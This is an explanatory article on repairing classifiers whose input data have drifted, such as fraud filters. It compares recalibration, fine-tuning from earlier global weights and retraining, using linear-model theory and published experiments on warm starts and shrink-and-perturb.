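# Adapting a drifted classifier by fine-tuning an earlier global model on few new samples

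## What is drift, and what are the ways to repair a drifted classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. A payment-fraud filter, for instance, takes the features of a payment (the amount, the country, the age of the account) and returns a probability that the payment is fraudulent. What it returns depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that run from a few dozen in a simple statistical model to many millions in a neural network. Training sets the weights. It needs labelled samples, here past payments that someone has already marked as fraudulent or genuine, and a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Gradient descent then lowers the average loss L by moving the weights w a small step in the direction in which L falls fastest:

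w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Training repeats this step many times, and one pass through all the samples is an epoch. A cold start begins training from random weights, while a warm start begins from the weights of an earlier model.

The procedure assumes that future payments will resemble past ones. Drift breaks this assumption. It is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between inputs and labels. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on the earlier years of five datasets, including school portraits, satellite images and hospital records, and tested them on the later years. Performance was on average 20% lower than on data from the training period. They had chosen datasets in which performance clearly drops, so the figure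 shows how much ordinary change over time can reduce performance, rather than the typical reduction.

### Kinds of drift

A payment has features x and a label y. P(x) is the mix of incoming payments, P(y) is the share that is fraudulent, and P(y|x) is the chance that a payment with features x is fraudulent.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, when the shop opens in a new country, the mix of payments changes, but each kind of payment is as risky as before. The shift does harm only where the filter had too few training samples to learn the risk correctly, and sometimes it does none. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined 590,000 transactions in which 190 of 428 features had shifted measurably between the earlier and later halves, and found that the accuracy loss was absent or inconsistent.

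In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), what each class looks like, stays the same. Suppose fraud rises from 1% to 4% of payments, but frauds and genuine payments look the same as before. If a payment's features are 20 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments, its odds of being fraudulent rise from 20 × 1/99, a probability of about 17%, to 20 × 4/96, about 45%. P(y|x) therefore changes too, but the odds of every payment rise by the same factor, 4.125. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed that a classifier can be corrected for this shift without new labels, using its known error rates. If the classifier flags 80% of frauds and 2% of genuine payments, and a share q of payments is fraudulent, it flags 0.80q + 0.02(1 − q) of all payments. If it flags 5.12% of payments in a month, q must be 4%.

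Concept drift is a change in the rule that links inputs to labels. For example, fraudsters learn to take over old accounts and make small purchases, so kinds of payments that were safe last year no longer are. The inputs alone may not reveal this change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so nobody can detect the change without labels.

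Drift in practice often combines a change in the inputs with a change in P(y|x), the rule linking inputs to labels, and papers use the terms inconsistently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" only for cases in which P(y|x) stays the same. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, as does *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). A paper that reports success against concept drift may therefore have tested only changes in the inputs. The narrow sense of the term, a change in P(y|x), is more useful for choosing a repair because that kind of change most needs new labels.

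Drift also differs in timing. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes all the main patterns, based on work at the travel site Booking.com. A new payment page causes abrupt drift on the day the code goes live. Attackers cause gradual drift as they do more of what succeeds and less of what the fraud filter blocks. They cause recurring drift when they retry an old attack to see whether the filter still catches it.

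### Two senses of "global model"

Fine-tuning to repair drift starts from the weights of a global model, a term with two meanings. In the pooled sense, one organisation gathers data from many sources or periods in one place and trains a model on all of it. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, cite QRISK3, a medical risk model built on the records of 1,309 general practices in England. They explain that data are pooled because a single hospital usually has little data, and a model fitted to little data tends to learn chance patterns in it.

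In the federated sense, many clients (banks, hospitals, phones) keep their data to themselves, train locally and send weight updates to a server, which combines them. Either way, the result is one set of weights that somebody can copy and train further. The owner of a pooled dataset can go back to the old samples, but no single party in a federation holds them all, so any repair that needs old data needs the clients' cooperation again.

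### The possible responses

| Response | Data needed | Starting weights | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | None | Deployed weights, unchanged | Monitoring |
| Recalibrate the outputs | A small set of new samples; under label shift, unlabelled inputs can do | Deployed weights, unchanged | Fitting one or two numbers, or a curve |
| Fine-tune on new samples | New samples only | Earlier global model | Labelling; a short training run; choosing step size and stopping point |
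| Warm start on old and new data | Stored old data plus new samples | Earlier model | Storage; labelling; a longer training run |
| New-data-only retraining | New samples, enough to set every weight | Random | Much labelling; a full training run |
| Pooled retraining | Stored old data plus new samples | Random | Storage; labelling; usually the longest run |

Leaving a classifier unchanged is right when the drift is harmless, but harmful drift can make it very inaccurate. Dasari tested a frozen classifier on simulated data streams with injected drift. After the drift, its accuracy was 50.5% on synthetic data, 48.9% on loan defaults and 28.7% on network intrusions, the last far worse than a coin toss. Training a new model on recent data at regular intervals raised accuracy to 65.8%, 70.4% and 84.4%, respectively. Updating the existing weights with one gradient step after every labelled sample,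 without ever retraining from scratch, gave 77.4%, 71.5% and 96.0%.

That result is weaker evidence for keeping the old weights than it appears, because the comparison was uneven. The incrementally updated model used every label as it arrived, while the refitted model was limited to 5 to 20 refits per stream. The classifier was also linear, and neural networks respond differently to a warm start. Still, Dasari attributes a small loss from refitting on the loan data to the fresh fit, which used only a short recent buffer and discarded what the model had learned before.

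As a rule of thumb, Dive into Deep Learning suggests keeping the existing weights and taking a few update steps on new data when the task changes slowly. If the task changes completely, as when a classifier of cats and dogs must instead sort white animals from black ones, it suggests collecting new labels and training from scratch. The rule is sensible in these two cases but gives little guidance for the many cases in between.

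### Recalibration, the lightest repair

Recalibration leaves the weights alone and corrects the probabilities that come out. The usual form, which *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* sets out, fits two numbers to the new samples:

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old)

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. A negative a means the model overstated risk overall, and a b below 1 means its predictions were too extreme. The label-shift example above needs only the intercept, since multiplying all odds by 4.125 is the same as setting a = log 4.125 ≈ 1.42 and b = 1.

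As long as b is positive, this method doesn't change how the filter ranks payments from most to least suspicious. It therefore can't help if fraudsters have changed their tactics and the filter now ranks the wrong payments highest.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared recalibration with retraining on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tracked its performance through 2018. They measured ranking quality by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer (0.5 is guessing). Without updates, the model had an average AUC of 0.608. Its average calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed default rates, was 0.035. Yearly recalibration reduced the calibration error to 0.026 but left the AUC at 0.608.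 Retraining each year on the previous three years of loans raised the AUC to 0.661 and reduced the calibration error to 0.025. The paper assumes that a retraining takes five times the resources of a recalibration.

Medical evidence is more favorable to recalibration. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every form of updating beat no updating, and refitting the model never did better than recalibrating it, though it often needed far more data. Sample size probably explains the difference, since three years of loans can provide enough data to re-estimate a whole model, while a few months of patients often cannot. The review *Learning from drops* concludes that the extent of an update should depend on the kind and size of the deterioration and the amount of new data. Fine-tuning falls between recalibration and refitting. It can change the ranking, which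 recalibration cannot, and it does not have to learn every weight from scratch on a few samples.

### "From scratch" names two different things

Most advice on maintaining deployed models assumes that updating means retraining from scratch. *Continual Learning* (2023) observes this of industry guidance, including a Google white paper. Two methods in the table start from random weights, and they are very different baselines for a fine-tuned model.

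*Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) treats new-data-only retraining, pooled retraining and fine-tuning as separate methods. Its typical test uses 20,000 images from four periods, of which only 4,000 come from the final period, the target. New-data-only retraining uses those 4,000 images, while pooled retraining uses all 20,000 together. Fine-tuning trains first on the 16,000 older images and then on the 4,000 new ones. It therefore uses 16,000 more images than new-data-only retraining. It uses the same images as pooled retraining, so comparing those two tests whether training on the old images first and the new ones last is better than mixing them.

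Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, test only the effect of the starting weights. Both of their models train on old and new data together, but one starts from earlier weights and the other from random ones. The warm-started model generalised worse, a result that people often cite against fine-tuning. Ash and Adams note that this does not conflict with the successes of transfer learning on small datasets. Fine-tuning can beat training from scratch in one study even if warm starts lose to it in another, because the scratch model in the first study may have had a fifth of the data that it had in the second.

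### One update, from alarm to redeployment

Drift detectors that watch the error rate need labels. Those that watch the inputs do not, but finding a change in P(y|x) typically takes labels, as Cerqueira and colleagues explain. Neither kind is very dependable. In 51 of 54 configurations on the fraud data that Dasari screened, a standard detector had used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms before the drift occurred. With frozen models, refitting on a fixed schedule beat refitting in response to alarms under both abrupt and gradual drift.

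A drift alarm is a reason to investigate, and the first thing to check is the data pipeline. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a failed table join that fills customers' activity counts with zeros. On a dashboard, this looks like a real fall in activity. The solution is to fix the join, because a model fine-tuned on the zeros would learn from false data.

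If the change is real, the team needs labels, which come slowly in fraud detection. Tax and colleagues report that an investigator's verdict takes minutes to days and a notice from a card issuer takes days to weeks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts common observation windows for fraud models at 120 days or more. The labels are also biased, because the team never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Some firms let a small random share of payments through to get an unbiased sample, accepting some additional fraud as a result.

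Once the new samples are labeled, the team sets some aside for testing and uses them to measure how much the deployed model's performance has dropped. If the model still ranks samples well and only its probabilities are off, recalibration is enough. If the ranking has worsened, the team fine-tunes a copy of the global model, which may or may not be the model now in service. It computes the loss on a small batch of new samples, moves the weights one small step down the gradient, and repeats this with further batches for perhaps a few epochs. It stops when the loss no longer falls on new samples held out from training. These samples should be separate from the test set, or the final score will overstate the model's performance. The old model stays in service during fine-tuning.

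The candidate then has to outperform the current model on the same test samples. In the credit-scoring pipeline of *AI-BAAM* (2025), a successful candidate is added to a registry of model versions and receives a small fraction of live traffic, called a canary release, before it takes over the rest. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues describe a system that retrains only after a drift signal, enough labels and a measured loss of accuracy, and puts every new model through a two-stage canary. If a model fails, the system restores its predecessor. If corrupted data caused the failure, it also blocks retraining until the data are clean or a long time limit expires.

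Such caution can worsen results. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for a single wrong prediction, Sadeghian and colleagues got better results on 11 of 13 data streams by removing the canary. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat routine retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties.

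## Why can a few training steps from old weights beat a fresh start?

A few new samples cannot determine all the weights of a large model. Training adjusts the weights until the model fits those samples, but whatever the samples don't determine keeps its starting value. Fine-tuning therefore beats training from random weights when the old weights are closer than random ones to the weights that suit the new data. Linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the input features, is the simplest case where we can calculate how large this advantage is and when fine-tuning does worse instead.

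### Training ends at the nearest perfect fit

Suppose a model has two weights and gets one new sample, in which both features equal 1 and the label is 4. Any two weights that add up to 4 fit this sample perfectly. The old weights are (1, 2), so the old model predicts 3. For squared error, the gradient is a multiple of the sample's features, so every step here changes both weights by the same amount. Training from the old weights therefore ends at (1.5, 2.5), while a fresh start from (0, 0) ends at (2, 2).

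Suppose the true new weights are (1.4, 2.6). Both models fit the sample, but the fine-tuned one is much closer to these values. The sample determined only the sum of the weights, not their difference. Fine-tuning kept the old difference of 1, close to the true 1.2, while the cold start kept a difference of 0.

The same thing happens with d weights and n samples whenever d is larger than n. Gradient descent can move the weights only along combinations of the n input vectors, and it ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) describes the fine-tuned model as the new rule in the directions that the samples cover plus the old weights in all other directions. If the labels contain no noise, the only remaining error comes from the difference between the old and new rules in the uncovered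 directions.

### The error after training

Real labels do contain noise, and a perfect fit reproduces it. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2025), in *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models*, calculate the result for large models. Their measure is the excess error, the mean squared difference between a model's predictions and the noise-free labels. Let e_a be the excess error of the old model on the new data, and σ² the variance of the label noise. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, fine-tuning to a perfect fit leaves an excess error of

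(1 − n/d)·e_a + σ²·n/(d − n)

The first term is the old model's error in directions the samples don't span. The n input vectors span n of the d directions and, on average, remove a share n/d of the squared gap. The second term is the error added by fitting noise in the labels. When n is far below d, many sets of weights fit the samples, and one of them lies close to the starting point. As n approaches d, few directions remain free, so the weights must move far to fit every error in the labels.

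Nothing in this derivation depends on where the starting weights came from. For a cold start from weights at or near zero, one only has to replace e_a with e_0, the excess error of a model whose weights are all zero. The result matches the formula for training without transfer that Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, give, apart from small corrections for finite samples. The noise term is the same for both starts, so the advantage of fine-tuning is

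(1 − n/d)·(e_0 − e_a)

Fine-tuning works better than a fresh start if e_a is smaller than e_0, and its advantage shrinks steadily as new samples accumulate. Once n exceeds d, only one set of weights fits best, and training to convergence reaches it from any starting weights.

As an example, take d = 1,000 weights, σ² = 0.25, e_a = 1 and e_0 = 4.

| New samples | Old model, unchanged | Fine-tuning to a perfect fit | Cold start to a perfect fit |
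|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 3.63 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 2.65 |

Fine-tuning does best at 500 samples. At 900 it still beats the cold start, but its error is more than twice that of the unchanged model. While n is below d, the cold start always has a higher error than the unchanged model. Its lowest error in that range is 1.75, at 750 samples.

Fine-tuning improves on the old model only if the fine-tuning formula gives an error below e_a, which requires n to be smaller than d·(1 − σ²/e_a), or 750 in the example. If σ² is at least as large as e_a, fine-tuning to a perfect fit doesn't help for any n below d. Ghane and colleagues prove that unequal feature variances raise the error when the old model's error is spread evenly across the directions of the input.

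Even an old model that is exactly right gets worse. With e_a = 0 and 500 samples, the formula gives an error of 0.25. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model that perfectly fits noisy new samples has a minimum error, which a more accurate old model does not reduce.

Ghane and colleagues checked their formulas in simulations with 1,000 weights and e_a = 1. The errors matched the predictions for inputs from all three differently shaped distributions. With the noisiest labels and unequal feature variances, the fine-tuned model was worse than the old one at every sample size.

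The analysis also covers a linear classifier with two classes, where the effect of fine-tuning depends on how far the classes overlap. Fine-tuning raised the error when the overlap was so large that even an ideal classifier would mislabel about 26% of cases, and lowered it when the ideal rate was about 6%. At about 16%, it raised the error when n was close to d and lowered it when n was smaller. The regression result therefore broadly carries over, in that fitting the samples perfectly raises the error when the classes are noisy.

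### Why a few steps can be better than many

All these errors are for a model trained until it fits perfectly. Stopping earlier avoids much of the noise, as we can see by looking at a single direction, or a single weight.

Let δ be the gap between the old weight and the true new one. The new samples on their own give an estimate of the true weight, and this estimate has a variance v. Zhao and colleagues' analysis implies v = σ²/(nγ), where γ is the variance of the inputs in this direction, so more samples and more varied inputs make the estimate better. Every step of gradient descent closes a fixed share of the gap between the current weight and the estimate. If training stops when a fraction a of the initial gap is left, the weight is a mixture, a parts old value and 1 − a parts estimate, and its expected squared error is

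a²δ² + (1 − a)²v

The first term falls as training goes on and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point, a = v/(δ² + v). The table shows this point for a large and a small drift, both with v = 0.25, if each step closes 10% of the remaining gap.

| Squared gap δ² | Best a | Steps needed | Error when stopped there | Error with no training | Error when trained to the end |
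|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | about 15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | about 2 | 0.042 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

After the large drift, training almost to the end adds little error. After the small drift, two steps reduce the error slightly, but 15 steps raise it to 0.16, about three times what it was before the update. A short run is therefore best when the drift is small compared with the noise in the new estimate. A longer run is better with more data. With four times as many samples, v falls to 0.0625, and the best stopping point for the small drift moves from about two steps to about six.

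Early stopping shrinks the weights towards their old values. Zhao and colleagues prove that it gives exactly the same weights as training to the end with a penalty of λ times the squared distance from the old weights, provided λ satisfies a = λ/(λ + γ). The best λ is σ²/(nδ²), which is large when the labels are noisy, the samples few and the drift small. Ordinary ridge regression uses the same kind of penalty but pulls the weights towards zero. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) makes the resemblance precise for a single training run and adds that early stopping helps only under certain conditions on the learning rate and the input variances.

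This suggests a fairer test of the old weights, because a cold start can also use a penalty to avoid fitting noise. Dar and colleagues compare the two pulls, towards the old weights and towards zero, each at its best strength. In their simplest setting the old weights win if

(drift between the two rules) + (estimation error of the old model) < (size of the new rule)

where each quantity is a squared distance. The left side is e_a and the right side is e_0, so the condition is the same as before. The benefit of the old weights is thus not a by-product of comparing them with a cold start that overfits.

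For the example, the formula gives errors of 0.92, 0.64 and 0.43 at 100, 500 and 900 samples for fine-tuning with the best pull, compared with 3.63, 2.20 and 1.08 for a cold start with its best pull towards zero. The damage at 900 samples has disappeared, and every additional sample now helps. At 100 samples the pull makes almost no difference to fine-tuning, because fitting so few samples perfectly hardly moves the weights.

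The best stopping point depends on δ², which nobody knows in advance. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) concede that their theoretically optimal stopping time is impossible to compute in practice, and they recommend the usual check on held-out samples instead. When there are very few new samples, holding some out makes the training set noticeably smaller.

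The paper extends the argument to transformers, the networks behind language models, which people usually fine-tune for only two to five epochs. If the network is wide enough, it behaves during fine-tuning almost like a linear model around its old weights. Stopping early then works roughly like a ridge penalty on the change in the weights. A short run suffices because the old model is already near the target and the linear approximation becomes less accurate with further training.

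Sun and Raskutti also derive a score that predicts how many samples a task needs. It measures how strongly a model's response to the new inputs concentrates in a few directions. They computed it from 100 samples per task for GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Amazon product reviews scored highest (0.62), followed by detecting paraphrases (0.55) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.51). In fine-tuning, tasks with higher scores needed fewer samples, and the model came near its best accuracy on the reviews with fewer than 500. The score also correctly predicted the order of three regression tasks. Six tasks are a small test, but the score needs so few samples that a team could try it before paying for labels.

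### Where the drift lies matters as well as its size

A real model has many directions, and training stops at the same time for all of them. Gradient descent moves fastest in the directions where the inputs vary most. The new samples also give the most reliable estimates in those directions, so learning them first usually helps. It becomes a problem when the rule has changed mainly in directions where the inputs vary little.

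Shachaf and colleagues tested this with 1,000 weights, 50 of which belonged to high-variance directions. They compared two old models equally far from the new rule. The first, wrong only in the high-variance directions, had the larger error with very few samples, but its error dropped quickly and reached zero well before there were as many samples as weights. The second was wrong only in the low-variance directions, so its errors did less harm at first but took far more samples to remove.

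In a second experiment, models trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 2 and 3, were fine-tuned on another pair, such as 5 and 6. With 15 new samples, a measure that accounts for the input variances explained about 89% of the variation in accuracy between pairs, while the plain distance between the old and new weights explained about 68%.

A uniform pull towards the old weights can also be much worse than a pull tuned separately for each direction, and Zhao and colleagues construct cases in which it is worse by an arbitrarily large factor. They also simulated 20 successive datasets of 150 samples each, with 200 weights. Fitting each dataset perfectly barely reduced the error over time. A uniform pull reduced it steadily when the input distribution stayed the same, but hardly at all under covariate shift. In both cases, tuning the pull for each direction brought the error close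 to that of training on all the data together. This method needs a stored summary of how the earlier inputs varied, but not the earlier samples. The simulations did not include concept drift.

### When the old weights do harm

Negative transfer occurs when e_a exceeds e_0. The clearest example is a complete reversal of the rule, where every new weight is the negative of the old one. The gap is then twice the length of the weight vector and its square is four times as large, so e_a = 4·e_0. In the running example, e_a would be 16, and fine-tuning on 100 samples would leave an error of 14.4, compared with 3.63 for the cold start.

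Old weights can do harm long before the new rule is the reverse of the old one. If the old and new weight vectors have the same length and an angle θ between them, then e_a = 2·(1 − cos θ)·e_0. This is below e_0 only if cos θ is greater than 1/2, so θ must be less than 60 degrees. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, prove the same threshold for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. If the old rule is unrelated to the new one, the vectors are at a right angle and e_a = 2·e_0, which is worse than a fresh start because fine-tuning leaves much of the old weights in place.

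In linear regression, a team can check the condition on a modest set of new labelled samples by comparing the old model's squared error with that of a model that always predicts zero. Label noise adds σ² to both errors, so it cancels in the comparison.

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, found an abrupt boundary between help and harm. A perceptron passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed function. They copied a random share of the old weights, froze them, trained the remaining weights on the new samples, and asked which share gave the lowest error. For regression with squared loss, no penalty and more samples than weights, the best share is either none or all. It jumps from one to the other when the similarity cos θ passes

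1 − c·(1/(α_t − 1) − 1/(α_s − 1))

Here α_t and α_s are the numbers of new and old samples per weight, and c depends on the fixed function. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, c is 0.5. With two new and four old samples per weight, copying helps when the similarity is above 0.67. With three new samples per weight instead of two, the threshold rises to 0.92. If the new dataset is larger than the old one, the threshold exceeds 1, so copying never helps.

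Copying every weight leaves the old model unchanged, so the jump is a switch between retraining on only the new data and not updating at all, with no useful compromise in between. For classification, again with two new and four old samples per weight, the corresponding formula guarantees that copying helps when the similarity is above about 0.85. The switch also occurred near this value in most of the simulated settings.

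Penalizing distance from the old weights allows a compromise that freezing them does not. In Dhifallah and Lu's regression simulations, this penalty gave the lowest error when the old and new rules were moderately similar. Copying all the old weights worked best when the rules were nearly identical, and ignoring the old model worked best when they had little in common. The sharp boundary therefore comes from copying and freezing weights. With a tuned penalty, the best compromise shifts gradually as the drift grows, as the formula for a shows.

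No method can make old data replace new labels once the rule has changed enough. In *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020) prove lower limits on the worst-case error of any algorithm that uses both datasets. If the two rules are close, every old sample is worth a fixed number of new ones. If they are far apart, the limit depends only on the number of new samples. These limits show which data matter, but they are too loose to be of much use for predicting an error. In the running example with 500 samples, the limit is about 0.002, while the best pull towards the old weights achieves an error of 0.64.

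### Useful features can survive a wrong rule

In a multilayer network, the earlier layers compute features and the last layer weights them. The old features may still suit the new task even if the old predictions are wrong. Tahir and colleagues study this under concept drift where the input distribution stays the same. When they train a deep linear network on unlimited old data, starting from very small weights, its features keep only the single direction that the old rule used.

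Linear probing, which trains only the last layer, can then do no more than rescale the old rule. However many new samples arrive, an error of sin²θ remains. Fine-tuning all the layers has no such floor. With noise-free labels, an angle of 45 degrees and a new rule of length 1, their formulas give these errors:

| New samples | Linear probing | Fine-tuning all layers | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
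| d/10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| d/2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Linear probing is slightly better than fine-tuning when samples are very scarce, but it soon falls behind. Beyond d/2 samples, it also performs worse than the cold start.

When the new rule reverses the old one, θ is 180 degrees and sin²θ is zero, so linear probing repairs the model almost perfectly by changing the sign of the last layer. Fine-tuning every layer to the nearest perfect fit does much worse here than a cold start. A layered network can therefore have a very large error on new data even though its features are exactly right, so the old model's error is an incomplete guide to whether reusing its weights will help.

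Tahir and colleagues prove that standard measures of the distance between two data distributions need not track the benefit of transfer. The size of the change a drift detector reports is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the old weights will help.

A repeat of the linear-probing test used nonlinear ReLU networks. The new rule was a network with 100 hidden units, and the old rule lacked some of them, so the old features could not express all of the new rule. The larger the missing share, the fewer new samples a cold start needed to overtake linear probing. Theory predicted the crossover well when samples were plentiful and less well when they were scarce. In further simulations, negative transfer disappeared when the old model's features were less specialised.

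Fine-tuning can also keep old features that are no longer useful. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) examines linear models in which each effective weight is a product of several trained numbers. In these models, fine-tuning has hardly any tendency to remove a feature that no longer matters, as long as its weight keeps the same sign. In a fraud filter, for example, a country code that once signalled fraud could keep its weight after the fraudsters have moved elsewhere. A weighted Lasso, a method that penalises the absolute size of each weight, does push such weights towards zero. The paper also proposes stopping training when the gradient for the next feature is no larger than noise alone would produce. With high probability, the model then picks up the relevant features it was missing and adds no false ones, but it can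 still keep irrelevant features from the old model.

### What the linear models leave out

In linear regression, the starting point only determines which of many perfect fits training reaches. In a deep network, it also affects how well training works, and the formulas above don't account for the damage that Ash and Adams measured in warm-started networks. Shachaf and colleagues find that deeper linear networks are less sensitive to a difference in scale between the old and new rules, so the plain distance between the weights becomes a poorer guide. Unlike nonlinear networks, linear networks can't represent more functions when layers are added.

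The two ways of extending the theory from linear regression to real networks rely on opposite assumptions. Sun and Raskutti assume a network so wide that its features barely change during fine-tuning, while the feature collapse described by Tahir and colleagues requires features to change a great deal during the original training. Practical networks may lie anywhere between the two, and neither theory gives a simple way to tell where a particular network lies.

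Most of the formulas also concern squared error, while a classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each case falls. A weight can move far from its true value without changing any decision, and a small shift near the boundary can change many. The conditions e_a < e_0 and σ² < e_a therefore show the direction in which drift, noise and sample size affect the result, but not the number of labels at which a deep classifier should switch from fine-tuning to retraining.

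## Does starting from old weights damage a neural network?

The linear formulas leave out plasticity loss, a trained network's reduced ability to learn well from further data. The best-known evidence for it is Ash and Adams's finding that warm-started networks classified unseen images less accurately than cold-started ones. Several later studies found the same gap, and one found none under standard training. Differences in training methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Nearly all of these experiments use far more data than a team repairing a drifted classifier is likely to have.

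### The size of the gap

Ash and Adams used three collections of small labelled images: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle), CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of object) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). They split each training set at random into two equal halves, trained a network on the first half to convergence, and then continued on both halves together. The competing network started from random weights and had both halves from the beginning. These are the accuracies for a ResNet, an image network with 18 layers, trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each weight:

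| Images | First half only | Warm start, then all data | Cold start on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.5% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| SVHN | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The warm-started network was better than its predecessor in every case, so the update was still worth making. But it got only about half of the improvement that the second half of the data could give on CIFAR-10, and about a third on CIFAR-100. Both networks fitted their training images equally well and differed only on images they had not seen.

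A simpler three-layer network lost 7.3 points on SVHN, although that dataset looks safe in the table. Logistic regression lost only half a point on CIFAR-10, because the starting weights matter little for a linear model with plenty of data.

The gap was smaller when the first phase covered a larger share of the data. It grew when Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,000 and, after each batch, trained to convergence on all the images added so far. A network that classified film reviews showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't limited to images.

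Their main experiments did not use data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as flipped or cropped ones). They also kept the learning rate, which controls the size of training steps, fixed, whereas most practitioners start with large steps and reduce them on a schedule. The gap persisted in an additional test with a schedule and batches of 10,000 images.

### What tuning could and could not fix

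A poor choice of settings could have caused the gap, so Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates, and let the settings differ between the two phases. Some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of the cold-started ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from. Training had apparently recovered the lost accuracy by overwriting most of what the networks had learned in the first phase.

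Regularisation made both warm-started and cold-started networks more accurate but did not close the gap between them. With a very weak penalty on large weights, the warm start reached 50.4% accuracy and the cold start 55.1%. The strongest penalty raised them to 63.9% and 72.7%. These tests used ordinary gradient descent, which gave lower accuracies than Adam. Penalising overconfident predictions and training on deliberately misleading inputs also left the cold start ahead.

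The gradients were a better clue. At the start of the second phase, the warm-started network already fits the first half of the images, so their loss is close to zero and they hardly affect the weights. The unseen images produce much larger gradients and largely determine the update. A cold-started network learns from all the images at once.

### Shrink and perturb

To restore the balance, Ash and Adams propose changing the weights once, just before training on the enlarged dataset:

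w ← λw + p

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number drawn separately for each weight. In a plain network with L layers, no bias terms and ReLU functions, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies every class score by λ to the power L. The same class still scores highest, so the predictions don't change, but the network becomes less confident in them.

In a network with three layers and two classes, setting λ to 0.6 multiplies the scores by 0.216. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 on an image from the first phase, while the wrong class leads by 2 on an unseen image. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the lead in score equals, in magnitude, the probability given to the wrong class.

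| Image | Wrong-class probability before shrinking | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, correct class leads by 10 | 0.0045% | 10% |
| Unseen, wrong class leads by 2 | 88% | 61% |

Before shrinking, the gradient for the unseen image is about 19,000 times as large as the gradient for the seen image. Afterwards it is about 6 times as large, and the network still makes the same predictions.

At λ = 1 the method is a warm start, and at λ = 0 only the random numbers are left. Smaller values of λ tended to improve accuracy but lengthen training. In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, λ = 0.6 matched the cold start's accuracy and trained much faster. Some smaller values were more accurate than the cold start and still saved time.

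Most of the benefit comes from shrinking the old weights rather than adding noise to them. In a test without shrinking, the plain warm start reached 50.8% accuracy in 14 minutes and the cold start reached 55.2% in 34 minutes. Adding the largest amount of noise to the warm start raised its accuracy to 54.4%, but training took 165 minutes. Shrinking only the last layer didn't help.

### Two explanations

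*DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simple model of why a network would generalise worse, which unequal gradients alone do not explain. In this model, each image contains features that it shares with others of its class, such as a cat's face, and noise specific to that image, such as the grass behind the cat. The network learns a feature only if it occurs in enough of the images the network cannot yet classify. It fits the remaining images by memorising their noise, which does not help it classify new images.

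Suppose a network learns a feature only if it occurs in at least 50 images that the network does not yet classify correctly, and each half of the dataset contains 30 such images. A cold start trains on all 60 together, so the network learns the feature. A warm start trains on only 30 in the first phase, which is too few, so the network memorises them instead. Memorised images produce no gradient, so only the other 30 count in the second phase, and the network memorises those too. Shin and colleagues prove that in this model a warm start is never more accurate than a cold start on all the data, though it always needs less training.

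Real networks behaved roughly as the model predicts. When Shin and colleagues stopped the first phase before the network reached about 50% accuracy, starting from its weights did no harm, but longer first phases caused damage. Ash and Adams had seen damage after only a few epochs, so any harmless period may be too short to be useful in practice.
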